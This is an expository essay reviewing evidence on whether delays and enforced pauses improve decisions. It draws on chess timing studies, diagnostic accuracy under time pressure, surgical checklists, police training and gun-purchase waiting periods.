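In all these calculations, evidence arrives gradually as the person thinks. But important information often arrives all at once, on a date the person cannot bring forward by thinking. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when building on land would be irreversible and better information is coming, the expected benefit of building now should be reduced, because building gives up the chance to use that information. This holds even for someone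 who does not mind risk.

Suppose a council can fell an old wood to make way for a housing scheme. The scheme has a 60 per cent chance of gaining the town £100,000 and a 40 per cent chance of losing it £80,000, and a survey due in a month will show which. Felling now is worth 0.6 × 100,000 − 0.4 × 80,000 = £28,000 on average, so a council choosing only between felling now and never felling would go ahead. Waiting for the survey costs £10,000 but lets the council keep the wood if the scheme would lose money. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 100,000 − 10,000 = £50,000 on average, which is £22,000 more than felling now.

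Waiting is better only because it avoids the bad outcome, an expected loss of £32,000. If delay cost more than that, the council should fell at once. It should also go ahead if it could cheaply undo the decision. For example, a temporary car park might offer the same gains and losses but be removable for £5,000 as soon as the survey came in. Starting it now would be worth 0.6 × 100,000 − 0.4 × 5,000 = £58,000, more than waiting. Waiting would be better only if removal cost more than £25,000.

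The pause has to last until the new information arrives. A two-week wait would end before the survey arrived, so the council would bear the losses from the delay and then face the same choice as before. If the survey might never arrive, and the council would fell the wood without it, a month's wait is worthwhile only when the chance of getting the survey is above about 31 per cent.

Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. If there is more than about a 37 per cent chance that the builder will walk away during the month, the council is better off acting now. Similarly, if a patient's tumour may spread before the next scan, a compulsory delay could remove the option it was meant to protect.

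## Checking whether experts gain from more time

The calculations so far assume that more thinking time brings more evidence, which is uncertain for experts. A grandmaster often sees a good move within seconds, and an experienced doctor may recognise an illness before the patient has finished describing it. If experts' first answers are nearly always the ones they would give an hour later, making them wait does no good. Chess and medicine are the best fields for testing this, because researchers can score each decision against an answer they have good reason to trust.

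### Thinking time in professional chess

A professional chess player usually has at least two hours for a game and decides how to divide them among the moves. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, the economists Uwe Sunde, Dainis Zegners and Anthony Strittmatter analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 games played between 2014 and 2017. All the players were rated at least 2,500, the rating a grandmaster must reach. The economists left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often know by heart. They used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, to find the best move in each remaining position. The players chose that move 56.5 per cent of the time and spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each move.

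Among one player's moves in a single game, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of finding the best move. Players think longer about harder positions, so the economists controlled for how much searching the program had to do, how much better the best move was than the second best, and how much time the player had left. With these controls, the drop was still 1.6 points per minute.

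By contrast, players tended to make better moves when they had more time left. Among moves that took equally long in similarly difficult positions, having ten more minutes on the clock was associated with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance of playing the best move. Moves 30 to 39, when players are often rushing to reach the extra time they receive at move 40, were about four percentage points less likely to be the best.

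Both results can be true because players decide when to stop thinking. As in Fudenberg and colleagues' model, they stop early when a good move is clear and continue when it is not, so a move that took ten minutes is more likely to be wrong than a quick one. But a move made after one minute in the same position might have been even worse.

Suppose instead that two players each move after three minutes. One has an hour left and stops thinking because the move looks sound. The other has four minutes left for ten moves and stops because time is running out. The first player demanded more evidence and will be right more often. The size of this effect is uncertain, since players with little time left may be short of it because they struggled earlier in the game.

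The economists also suggest that long thought helps little in complex positions, because players who thought for a long time there were especially likely to choose the wrong move. That pattern reversed when the economists measured how much worse each move was than the best one, instead of whether it was the best. The pattern also has the same weakness as the main result, since the players who thought longest were probably those who found the position most confusing.

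*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, by Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), is an extended analysis of chess moves. According to Silicon Canals, it covers more than 215,000 moves from around 3,600 games, and faster moves were better in classical, rapid and blitz chess. The Neuroscience News headline *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* makes a causal claim that these data cannot support, because nobody made the players think for longer. In the same article, Sunde gives the more plausible reading that decision time reflects how difficult the player finds the position.

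### Giving chess players more or less time

Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*, avoided this problem by comparing the first move each player considered with the move the same player chose after five minutes, using tactical positions with a clear best move. Deliberation significantly improved the choices of both experts and weaker players, in easy positions as well as hard ones. The first move may not have been a snap judgement, because players in similar studies spent an average of two or three minutes taking in a position before they proposed anything.

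Tournament formats provide another comparison, because the organisers set the pace. Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games that the same top grandmasters played against one another at classical pace, with about three minutes per move, and at rapid pace, with less than 30 seconds. They counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the computer's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones.

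Chabris and Hearst called this loss substantial. Gobet disagreed in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. Cutting the time more than sixfold raised the number of blunders by only 36.5 per cent, and Gobet thought the increase would have been larger if looking ahead were the main source of a grandmaster's skill. At 40 moves a game, that is one extra blunder in about 14 games. But Gobet also noted that the computer analysis mostly caught gross tactical mistakes, and that small errors may lose more games at this level. The blunder count may therefore understate how much the extra time helped.

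Recent work on larger samples also finds that time helps. The economist Salant and a co-author used hundreds of millions of chess moves by experienced players to study positions where the best move was complicated. Players missed such moves more often than simple ones, but less so with more time or skill. Stronger players made better use of extra time. Silicon Canals describes a 2026 study of 20 grandmasters, seven of them world champions, in which severe time pressure made the same player more likely to blunder.

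Time is only one influence on errors, and often not the largest. In *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, Collins reports research by Ashton Anderson and colleagues in which the difficulty of a position could predict the risk of a mistake better than the player's skill or the time available. They measured difficulty by the share of possible moves that were blunders. Someone who wants fewer mistakes may therefore do better to find the decisions where mistakes are most likely and spend extra time on those than to slow down every decision equally.

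### Fast and slow diagnoses

Doctors who choose their own pace resemble the chess players. In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) gave 75 Canadian medical graduates 25 written cases. Faster diagnoses were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.54 between time and accuracy. The relation held in 23 of the 25 individual cases, and it remained after the researchers controlled for the graduates' examination scores.

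Quick diagnoses might be more accurate only because better doctors work faster. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* by comparing how long the same doctors took to reach right and wrong diagnoses. The 117 residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) took 115 seconds on average to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 to reach a wrong one. They probably took longer on the cases they individually found hard, much as in chess.

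A hospital that relied on doctors to decide which cases deserve a second look would miss many mistakes. Staal and colleagues found that a resident's confidence was about 12 points higher, on a scale of 100, for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones. But residents who were more confident overall were hardly more accurate than the rest. The residents wanted to look something up in 68 per cent of the cases they got wrong and 59 per cent of those they got right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

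In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues asked 96 second-year residents to diagnose 20 cases as quickly as possible without making mistakes. A year later they asked another 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group took 69 seconds per case and got 44.5 per cent right, while the careful group took 89 seconds and got 45.0 per cent right. The study was not a randomised experiment, because the groups came from different years, and it could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

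Monteiro, Sherbino and Ilgen (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, did randomise participants, giving fast or slow instructions to 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians. They again found no significant difference in accuracy between the two instructions. The experienced physicians were faster and more accurate than the residents.

Alqahtani used a harsher method in three experiments with senior residents in Saudi Arabia. After each of eight cases, residents in the hurried group saw on-screen bars that showed them behind schedule, however fast they had worked. The other group worked at its own pace. In the second and third experiments, written messages also urged the hurried group to speed up. The second experiment appeared separately as *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (2016).

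| Study | Residents | Seconds per case, hurried and unhurried | Accuracy, hurried and unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 204 | 69 and 89 | 44.5% and 45.0% |
| Alqahtani, first experiment | 37 | 144 and 156 | 52.5% and 53.5% |
| Alqahtani, second experiment | 42 | 96 and 152 | 33% and 51% |
| Alqahtani, third experiment | 75 | 86 and 182 | 44% and 53% |

The accuracy figures for Alqahtani's experiments give half marks for partly correct diagnoses.

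The clearest difference between the experiments that found harm from hurrying and those that did not is how much time the doctors lost. In Alqahtani's first experiment, the hurried residents worked only about 8 per cent faster than the others, and the two groups were equally accurate. Norman and colleagues' quick group used about a fifth less time than the careful group. In the two experiments that found harm, the hurried residents used 37 and 53 per cent less time. However, accuracy did not fall in proportion to the time lost, and it fell more in the smaller experiment.

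Being told repeatedly that they were late may have harmed the residents' work, beyond the effect of having less time. In the third experiment, the hurried group rated their stress at 5.8 on a nine-point scale, against 4.7 for the others. They also remembered considering fewer plausible alternatives, 0.37 per case against 0.51. Stress did not predict how many alternatives a resident considered, which suggests that the hurried residents considered fewer because they had less time. The experiment cannot show how much stress and lack of time each contributed to the errors.

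Alqahtani proposes two further explanations, difficulty and experience. A doctor doesn't need extra time for an obvious case, and extra time won't supply knowledge of a disease the doctor has never learned about. In the first experiment, residents spent about twice as long on the complex cases as on the straightforward ones but scored only about 25 per cent on the complex cases, compared with 80 per cent on the straightforward ones. Only one resident correctly diagnosed the case of septic shock.

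This is plausible, but difficulty explains the contrast with Norman and colleagues' study less well. In the experiments where time pressure did harm, the unhurried residents scored 51 and 53 per cent, not far above the 45 per cent in their study. When Alqahtani reanalysed only the four hardest cases in the second experiment, the effect of time pressure was no longer statistically significant, but with 42 people and half the cases, this is weak evidence that the effect had gone. The more experienced half of the residents also showed no significant loss, but there were only about 20 of them.

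Newer evidence has not settled the matter either. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, a 2025 study of 39 emergency physicians, found that time pressure made them work faster but did not significantly change whether they considered a blood clot in the lung. A study this small could have missed a sizeable effect.

Alqahtani's experiments measure the harm from rushing people, not the effect of an enforced pause. Norman and colleagues' instructions to be careful come closer to a pause, but they added 20 seconds with almost no gain.

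Returning to an answer may help more. In *Blink or think*, 500 residents taking a certification examination changed 12 per cent of their answers to diagnosis questions, or about ten out of 80. Changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as changes from right to wrong, for a net gain of at most about three questions. Reflection seemed to help most on complex cases. The residents chose which answers to revisit, and they might have gained less if they had been forced to revisit every answer.

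Extra time helped much more when people could use it to find information. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants first answered clinical questions from memory. Even with no time limit, they got only about a third right, roughly what they would have scored by guessing among the three possible answers. When they then searched the medical literature, those under high time pressure got 41.0 per cent right, those under medium pressure 54.9 per cent, and those under low pressure 64.7 per cent, nearly double their score from memory.

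### Patent examiners and judges

The US patent office gives its examiners a set number of hours for each application and cuts that number as they are promoted. An examiner in a top grade gets roughly half as long as a beginner for the same kind of application. Their work shows what happens when officials face a quota for years, which tests using written cases on a screen leave out. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. As their hours fell, the examiners scrutinised applications less closely and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

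The office cuts the time it allows examiners when it promotes them because experienced examiners should need less. The results suggest that it cuts more time than experience saves. Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners with their earlier selves, so a tendency to promote lenient people cannot explain the results. But promotion can also bring more authority and less supervision, so the study isolates the effect of time less well than a randomised trial would.

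The errors also tended to favor granting applications. To reject one, an examiner has to find earlier inventions and write down the reasons. Granting it takes less work, so an examiner who runs out of time will tend to grant it. More hours would probably lead to more rejections, whereas a pause that only reduced random mistakes would not.

Overloaded judges seem to lean towards the easier outcome as well. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Bert Huang (2011) studied US federal appeals courts after 2002, when a surge of cases from one agency raised the caseloads of two courts by more than 40 per cent and barely affected the others. The two overloaded courts began overturning lower courts' rulings less often in unrelated civil cases. Upholding a ruling usually takes less explanation than overturning it. The reversal rate does not show how many of the upheld rulings were wrong, so the study is better evidence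 that workload changes decisions than that it makes them worse.

### When a quick judgement deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein argues for leaving experts alone. He studied fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire in front of them, thought of one response, imagined how it would go, and acted unless they saw a problem. In Klein's best-known story, a lieutenant ordered a crew out of a burning house because something felt wrong, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The fire was in the basement, and an enforced pause could have killed the crew.

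Chess offers some support. Adriaan de Groot, a pioneer in the study of chess thinking, judged that world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. In 1988, Klein and colleagues compared normal and speed chess and found only a small loss of quality. Gobet notes the criticism that two grandmasters rated the moves in that study by eye, and their ratings failed to separate masters from much weaker players even in normal games. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* found that results in five-minute games closely tracked players' overall strength. This shows that the best fast players are also the best slow players, but all of them might still play better with more time.

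The advantage of a first idea also depends on skill. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Raab (2022) asked chess players for a fast choice, other candidate moves and then their best choice. Less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure. When Raab repeated the design with slightly lower-rated players, the first move they thought of was not clearly better than the later ones. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) similarly reports that intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well, in judgements about basketball and about whether designer handbags were genuine.

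Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, compared views with Klein in 2009. They had expected to disagree about a good deal, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a real opportunity to learn those cues. A feeling of certainty is not a reliable guide. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate. *Expert intuition* points out that years in the job are no substitute for these conditions, because some experienced people perform no better than others on essential tasks.

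Chess meets these conditions almost perfectly. A firefighter soon sees whether water has cooled a room. An emergency doctor may send a patient home and never learn that the diagnosis was wrong, and a patent examiner rarely learns what happened to a weak patent. The quick judgements of doctors and examiners therefore deserve less trust than a grandmaster's, even if made with the same confidence.

The two conditions do not determine whether a pause would help. The chess experts in Moxley and colleagues' study met both conditions and still chose better moves after thinking. In an unpredictable environment, slow judgement may be no better than fast judgement.

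### Signs that a decision will gain from time

- A deadline, quota or queue makes people stop before they are satisfied. This was true of the rushed chess players and probably of the patent examiners.
- There is something useful to do with the time, such as searching the literature, calculating a few moves ahead or looking for an earlier invention.
- The case is neither obvious nor beyond what the person knows or can find out.
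- When people record a first answer and later reconsider it, they correct more mistakes than they introduce. An organisation can test this on old cases before it imposes a pause.
- The person has had little prompt feedback on similar decisions, so a strong first impression is weak evidence that the answer is right.

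## Deciding what should happen during the pause

Extra time helped people answer clinical questions when they could use it to search the literature, but did almost nothing for residents who were only told to be careful. Whoever imposes a pause therefore has to decide whether to leave the time empty or give people something to do. An empty pause takes fewer resources and is easier to enforce, and it may be enough if the only aim is to let anger fade.

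### Ten minutes before answering an unfair offer

Economists often study anger about money with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People usually turn down very low offers, even though accepting would leave them richer.

Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students play an ultimatum game over €10. Some responders decided as soon as they saw the offer and filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Others spent about ten minutes on the questionnaire between seeing the offer and deciding. Those who decided at once accepted none of the €1 offers and 16 per cent of the €2 offers, while those who had to wait accepted 66 and 75 per cent. The questionnaire came in three versions, with questions about matters such as favourite colours, intelligence-test puzzles or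 social justice, and the version made no detectable difference. The percentages are rough, because each condition had only 42 responders and only some received a low offer.

The responders who waited may not have decided better. They left with more money, but rejection punishes greed, and the threat of it is one reason proposers make decent offers. Grimm and Mengel calculate that the most profitable offer was €5 without the delay and only €1 with it, so a pause that calms one side of a dispute can reward the other side for behaving badly. The proposers knew about the delay in advance and made somewhat more offers of €0 or €1 when there was one, although this difference just missed statistical significance.

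A much longer wait had a less consistent effect. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015), in *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, ran the game over the internet with a 24-hour cooling-off period. The wait made people less likely to reject unfair offers when they played for tickets in a lottery with several large prizes. It made no difference when they played for cash, as Grimm and Mengel's students did. People may let go of a grievance more readily when doing so could win them a large prize. But the two cash experiments had different results, so an empty pause can't be relied on to calm people down.

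### Knowing the choice before the wait begins

Waiting can also help people who are tempted to put off something unpleasant. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022), in *Waiting to Choose*, recruited 122 people online to count the zeros in tables of ones and zeros, which took about a minute per table. Participants divided the tables between two one-hour work periods. Putting work off usually meant doing more of it, and on the steepest terms, 40 tables in the first hour became 60 if left until the second. The session length was fixed, so nobody could leave early by finishing the tables sooner.

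People who chose as soon as they saw the terms assigned an average of 30.4 tables to the first hour. Those who had to wait an hour between seeing the terms and choosing assigned 35.4, and so had less work overall. Those who waited put all the work in the first hour in 73 per cent of their choices, compared with 46 per cent for those who chose at once.

Two other groups help explain why. One waited an hour before seeing the terms, then chose much as if they had not waited. The other chose immediately, but for work that would begin an hour later. This group put 31.6 tables in the first work period, significantly fewer than people who saw the terms and then waited, so the delay before the work does not fully explain the benefit. The benefit seems to have come from having the particular choice in mind during the hour, even though people reported spending that time cooking, reading or watching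 television.

Imas and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 72 people in a laboratory, where nobody could use a phone or discuss the choice. The average rose from 29.6 tables to 33.8. Right after choosing, participants answered trick questions they had not seen before. Those who had waited did no better, so the wait had not made them more careful in general.

The third experiment took place in a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The researchers gave 258 customers a coupon for a bag of flour that gained another bag for each day the customer kept it, up to five. Some could redeem it at once, while for the rest the whole schedule began a day later. Of those who could redeem it at once, 25 per cent took the single bag, compared with 9 per cent of those who had to wait a day for it. This comparison is harder to interpret than the others because the first group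 were already in the shop when they chose, and some may have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later.

A waiting period should therefore begin when people learn exactly what they are choosing between. A borrower who learns the interest rate only on the last day of a three-day wait has at most one day to consider it.

### The claim that distraction beats thinking

If people only have to keep the choice somewhere in mind, perhaps they don't need to think about it deliberately. In *On Making the Right Choice*, Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) went further and argued that people should not deliberate over complicated choices. They theorized that conscious thought is precise but can handle only a few facts at once, while unconscious thought can combine many. By this theory, someone choosing oven gloves should think hard, while someone choosing a house should take in the facts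 and then do something else before deciding.

In the first experiment, participants read about four imaginary cars. The best had 75 per cent good features and the worst 25 per cent. Half the participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while the other half solved anagrams. When participants had read four facts about each car, those who thought about the cars generally chose well. When they had read twelve, those who thought about the cars did poorly, and those who solved anagrams did better. Each condition contained only 18 to 22 people, and each person made one choice, so a few lucky guesses could have changed the result.

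Dijksterhuis and colleagues also asked shoppers how much they had thought about a purchase and, some weeks later, how satisfied they were with it. Among people who bought furniture from IKEA, those who had thought more were less satisfied. But the shoppers decided for themselves how long to think, and some may have thought longer because every option had a flaw, which could also explain why they were less satisfied.

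Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested the claim on 399 students, under the conditions that the theory's supporters had identified as most favourable. Each student chose once after deliberating and once after three minutes of word puzzles. They picked the best car or flat 58.2 per cent of the time after deliberating and 61.9 per cent after the puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

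The researchers also combined 61 results from published experiments, including their own. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured deliberation, and 45 showed no significant difference. The significant results favouring distraction came from the less precise studies, which suggests that journals published small experiments when they happened to work. On average, distraction appeared to help by 0.15 standard deviations. Correcting for missing studies reduced this to 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.14. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found no significant benefit for medical decisions either.

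A less noticed result from the same large experiment matters more for enforced pauses. Half the students had to deliberate for the full three minutes, while the rest could stop when they liked and took 23 seconds on average. The first group spent nearly eight times as long but chose correctly only slightly more often, 59.4 per cent of the time against 56.9 per cent, and the difference was again not significant.

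One likely reason is that the students had nothing left to examine. Each fact had appeared on its own for two and a half seconds, and only the names and pictures stayed on the screen during the deliberation. A student who had forgotten which flat was noisy could not look it up. A buyer who could reread the brochures might well have gained from the extra minutes.

### Answering at once and then again

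To find out what reflection corrects, researchers need to know what people would have said without it. In the two-response method, people give the first answer that comes to mind, see the problem again and then give a final answer with as much time as they like.

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used this method on problems in which a tempting answer is wrong. In one kind, people learn that a group contains 995 computer technicians and five boxers, and that a person picked from it at random is strong. Most say the person is a boxer, but a technician is more likely because there are so many more of them. In the other kind, people judge whether a conclusion follows logically. "Roses are flowers" does not follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water", but people tend to accept it because they know it is true.

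The difficulty with the method is making sure that the first answer really is a quick one. Bago and De Neys therefore ran four experiments. The first merely asked people to be quick. The second gave them three seconds, about as long as other people had needed just to read the problem and click on something. The third made them remember a pattern of dots while giving their first answer, which left less capacity for working the problem out. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots. The results were similar throughout, and the averages were:

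| First answer and final answer | Group problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong both times | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Of the correct final answers, 75 per cent on the group problems and 88 per cent on the logic problems had been correct from the start, so looking only at final answers could overstate how much careful thought helped. People corrected only about 15 per cent of their wrong first answers on the group problems and 11 per cent on the logic problems. They also changed some right answers to wrong ones, so the net gain in accuracy from reconsidering was about seven percentage points on the group problems and two and a half on the logic problems.

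Some of the right first answers must have been luck, since each problem had only two possible answers, but luck can't explain most of the pattern. On similar problems where the tempting answer was correct, people were right both times in 90 per cent of the group problems and 73 per cent of the logic problems, so they weren't just clicking at random.

These figures suggest that a delay may achieve little when people already have everything they need to answer. Those who were right have nothing to gain, and most of those who were wrong see no reason to change their minds. The figures may understate the effect of an enforced pause, because the second stage allowed more time without requiring it. In earlier experiments with this method, people spent little time rethinking, and a compulsory wait might have made some of them reconsider.

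### Asking for reasons and teaching people to spot errors

Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, compared waiting with other ways of making people think. They gave 1,748 people online four trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second (second, not first). They told one group to think for at least 20 seconds before each answer, with a timer on the screen. Another group had to write at least a sentence explaining each answer. A third group first did a short training exercise, in which they answered three questions that illustrated common errors, read why the tempting answers were wrong, and wrote down what they had learned.

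The written reasons and the training both improved scores, but the researchers found no evidence that the delay did. People could submit an answer before the 20 seconds were up, and on average they obeyed the instruction only 67 per cent of the time. The researchers rightly kept everyone in the analysis, which avoids the selection problem in Bouwmeester and colleagues' study. But it also means that they tested a recommended pause, not an enforced one.

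In a larger experiment, reported in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) assigned 3,667 people to 18 conditions, including delays of 10 and 20 seconds. A brief delay again failed to have the intended effect. The longer version of the training worked best, and the researchers also recommend asking people for reasons or paying them for correct answers, but not making them wait.

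The time that people spent on the test is revealing:

| Condition | Median time on the test | Median time for the whole study |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 93 seconds | 458 seconds |
| 10-second delay | 100 seconds | 466 seconds |
| 20-second delay | 139 seconds | 500 seconds |
| Payment for correct answers | 105 seconds | 478 seconds |
| Written reasons | 389 seconds | 760 seconds |
| Longer training | 127 seconds | 800 seconds |

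The longer training improved people's answers more than the 20-second delay did, even though the trained group spent slightly less time on the test, so extra time on the questions can't explain the training's advantage. Extra time could partly explain the benefit of giving reasons, since participants who gave them took about four times as long as people with no intervention, although they must have spent much of that time typing.

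Both methods have drawbacks. The longer training added nearly six minutes to the study, which is reasonable for someone who will make hundreds of similar decisions but a nuisance for someone who will make one. It also came just before a test full of the traps it warned about, so the benefit may be smaller a month later or on a different kind of mistake. Asking for reasons can backfire. Isler and colleagues cite research in which justification made decisions worse, especially where people were inclined to argue for what they wished to be true. For example, a manager who has to defend a favourite project in writing may build a stronger case for it without reconsidering whether it is a good idea.

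### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist sets out what the team should check during three short pauses, which come before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each pause, someone reads out a few items and the team confirms them. These include who the patient is, where to cut, whether the patient has allergies and whether anyone has left a sponge inside.

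*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Alex Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared nearly 4,000 patients treated before eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist with about as many treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The share of patients who received all six of the basic precautions that the researchers tracked, such as antibiotics at the right time, rose from 34 to 57 per cent.

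David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found much less benefit in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared outcomes in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with those in the three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Complications barely changed. The results are compatible with anything from a one-fifth reduction in the odds of death to a slight increase, but not with a reduction close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

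The most discussed explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the list. The province required hospitals to publicly report how often they used it, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. But a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is scrubbing in another room, and the operation will be counted the same as one where the whole team stopped and talked. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who became a leading researcher on patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the study that incomplete use was the most likely reason for the result. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had local teams to introduce the checklist and help staff learn it, while Ontario's hospitals each introduced it in their own way. Three months may also have been too short for habits to change.

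This explanation is plausible, but people could use it to excuse any failure. To test it, researchers would have to observe operations and check whether patients did better when teams used the checklist properly. Even then, careful teams might get better results for other reasons.

The hospitals also differed in how much room they had to improve. A reminder to give antibiotics on time can't save lives at a hospital that already does so. Half of the hospitals in the first study were in poorer countries, where more patients died to begin with and the fall in deaths was clearest.

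The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from that of other improvements made at the same time, and staff who knew researchers were watching may have taken more care. The number of deaths was small, a few dozen in each period. The effect of a checklist probably depends on what a hospital was failing to do before, and neither study supports a single figure for all hospitals.

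### Teaching police officers to consider other explanations

A police officer can't stop for a checklist while someone is reaching into a jacket, so Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah tried to change how officers think beforehand. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (2023) describes their programme, which taught Chicago officers to notice when they had jumped to a conclusion and to consider other explanations. For example, a man who ignores a shouted order may be defiant, but he may also be deaf, confused or frightened.

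The researchers randomly assigned 2,070 officers to take the training or carry on as usual. In later tests, trained officers considered more evidence and thought of more explanations for what people were doing. On the street over the following four months, they used non-lethal force 23 per cent less and made 23 per cent fewer discretionary arrests, the minor kind that an officer can choose not to make.

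Trained officers were about as active as the others and less likely to be injured on duty, which is evidence against the idea that they used force less often because they were avoiding trouble or hesitating when they should have acted. The trial is stronger evidence than either checklist study because officers were chosen for the training at random. But it doesn't show which part of the programme mattered or whether officers took longer to act, since they may have learned to see more in the same few seconds.

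### Time alone and time with a task

Pausing with nothing to do sometimes changed decisions when people had a grievance or faced a trade-off in their own lives. It did not measurably help people choose between cars whose details they could no longer look up, and it helped people who misread trick questions less than training did. Those people needed either the missing facts or a reason to doubt their first answer, and waiting provides neither. The evidence for adding a task to the pause is stronger, but no surgical team in these studies paused for the same length of time without doing the checklist, so the studies can't show how much of any benefit came from stopping alone.

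A task is also harder to enforce than an empty pause. A machine can enforce a ten-minute wait exactly, but it can't easily detect whether someone has considered the question or just typed "looks fine". A designer who adds a task should therefore choose one that produces something a colleague can check, such as the patient's name read from the wristband or the one fact that would change the decision. The pause then needs to last only as long as it takes to find that information.

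## Waiting periods before buying a gun

A waiting period delays a gun purchase without requiring the buyer to do anything, in the hope that an urge to kill or to die will pass before the weapon arrives. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, examined American purchase delays and found the idea more plausible for suicide than for murder. Many suicidal crises are short. Edwards and colleagues cite research in which 70 per cent of people who survived a nearly fatal attempt had deliberated for less than an hour, and most survivors eventually die of causes other than suicide.

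A waiting period can delay only people who don't already have a gun and would buy one from a dealer. Kellermann and colleagues (1992) found that in Tennessee and Washington State, about 5 per cent of people who died by gun suicide had obtained the gun within the previous two weeks. A smaller study in New Hampshire, which had no waiting period, found that at least 8 per cent had bought or rented the gun within the previous week. Even a waiting period that prevented every such death would therefore cut gun suicides by roughly a tenth at most. Waiting periods may not affect most murderers either, since about 80 per cent of criminal offenders report getting their guns from illegal or second-hand sources.

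A waiting period could prevent more deaths if some buyers never came back for the gun, because a gun stays dangerous for years. In *The Association Between the Purchase of a Handgun and Homicide or Suicide*, Cummings and Koepsell compared 353 suicide victims and 117 homicide victims with similar people. Buying a handgun was associated with about twice the risk of either death, and the higher risk lasted more than five years. But people in danger may be more likely to buy a gun, so the purchase may not have caused all of the extra risk.

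If waiting periods work by giving people time to cool off, gun deaths should fall soon after a law takes effect, deaths by other means should stay level or rise slightly, and making the wait longer than the crisis should prevent few additional deaths.

### What happened when states changed their laws

In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin followed every change in state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. They compared how gun deaths changed in states that adopted a wait with how they changed elsewhere over the same years, adjusting for income, alcohol consumption, age and other differences. They counted a permit system as a wait if it covered both dealers and private sellers.

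Waiting periods were associated with about 17 per cent fewer gun homicides, or 36 fewer a year in an average state. The range of uncertainty is roughly 5 to 28 per cent. Luca and colleagues calculated that waiting periods were preventing about 750 gun homicides a year in the 17 states that had them in 2014, counting Washington, D.C., and that the other states could prevent another 910 a year by adopting them.

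The federal Brady Act provided a separate test of waiting periods. From February 1994 to November 1998, it required a background check and a five-day wait for handguns bought from licensed dealers. Only 19 states gained a new waiting period, because the rest already had one or ran an instant check that exempted them. Congress set the date, so these states had not adopted the wait in response to their own crime rates.

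The table shows the change in deaths that went with a waiting period in three versions of the analysis:

| Version | Gun homicides | Other homicides | Gun suicides | Other suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, 1977–2014 | −17% | −3% | −7% | −1% |
| Same, with a separate trend for each state | −12% | −3% | −1% | +5% |
| Brady Act, 1990–1998 | −17% | −7% | −6% | +2% |

The changes in gun homicides are statistically significant in all three versions, but the changes in gun suicides are significant only in the first and last. Without the economic and demographic controls, which were missing for the earliest years, the fall in gun suicides was 11 per cent.

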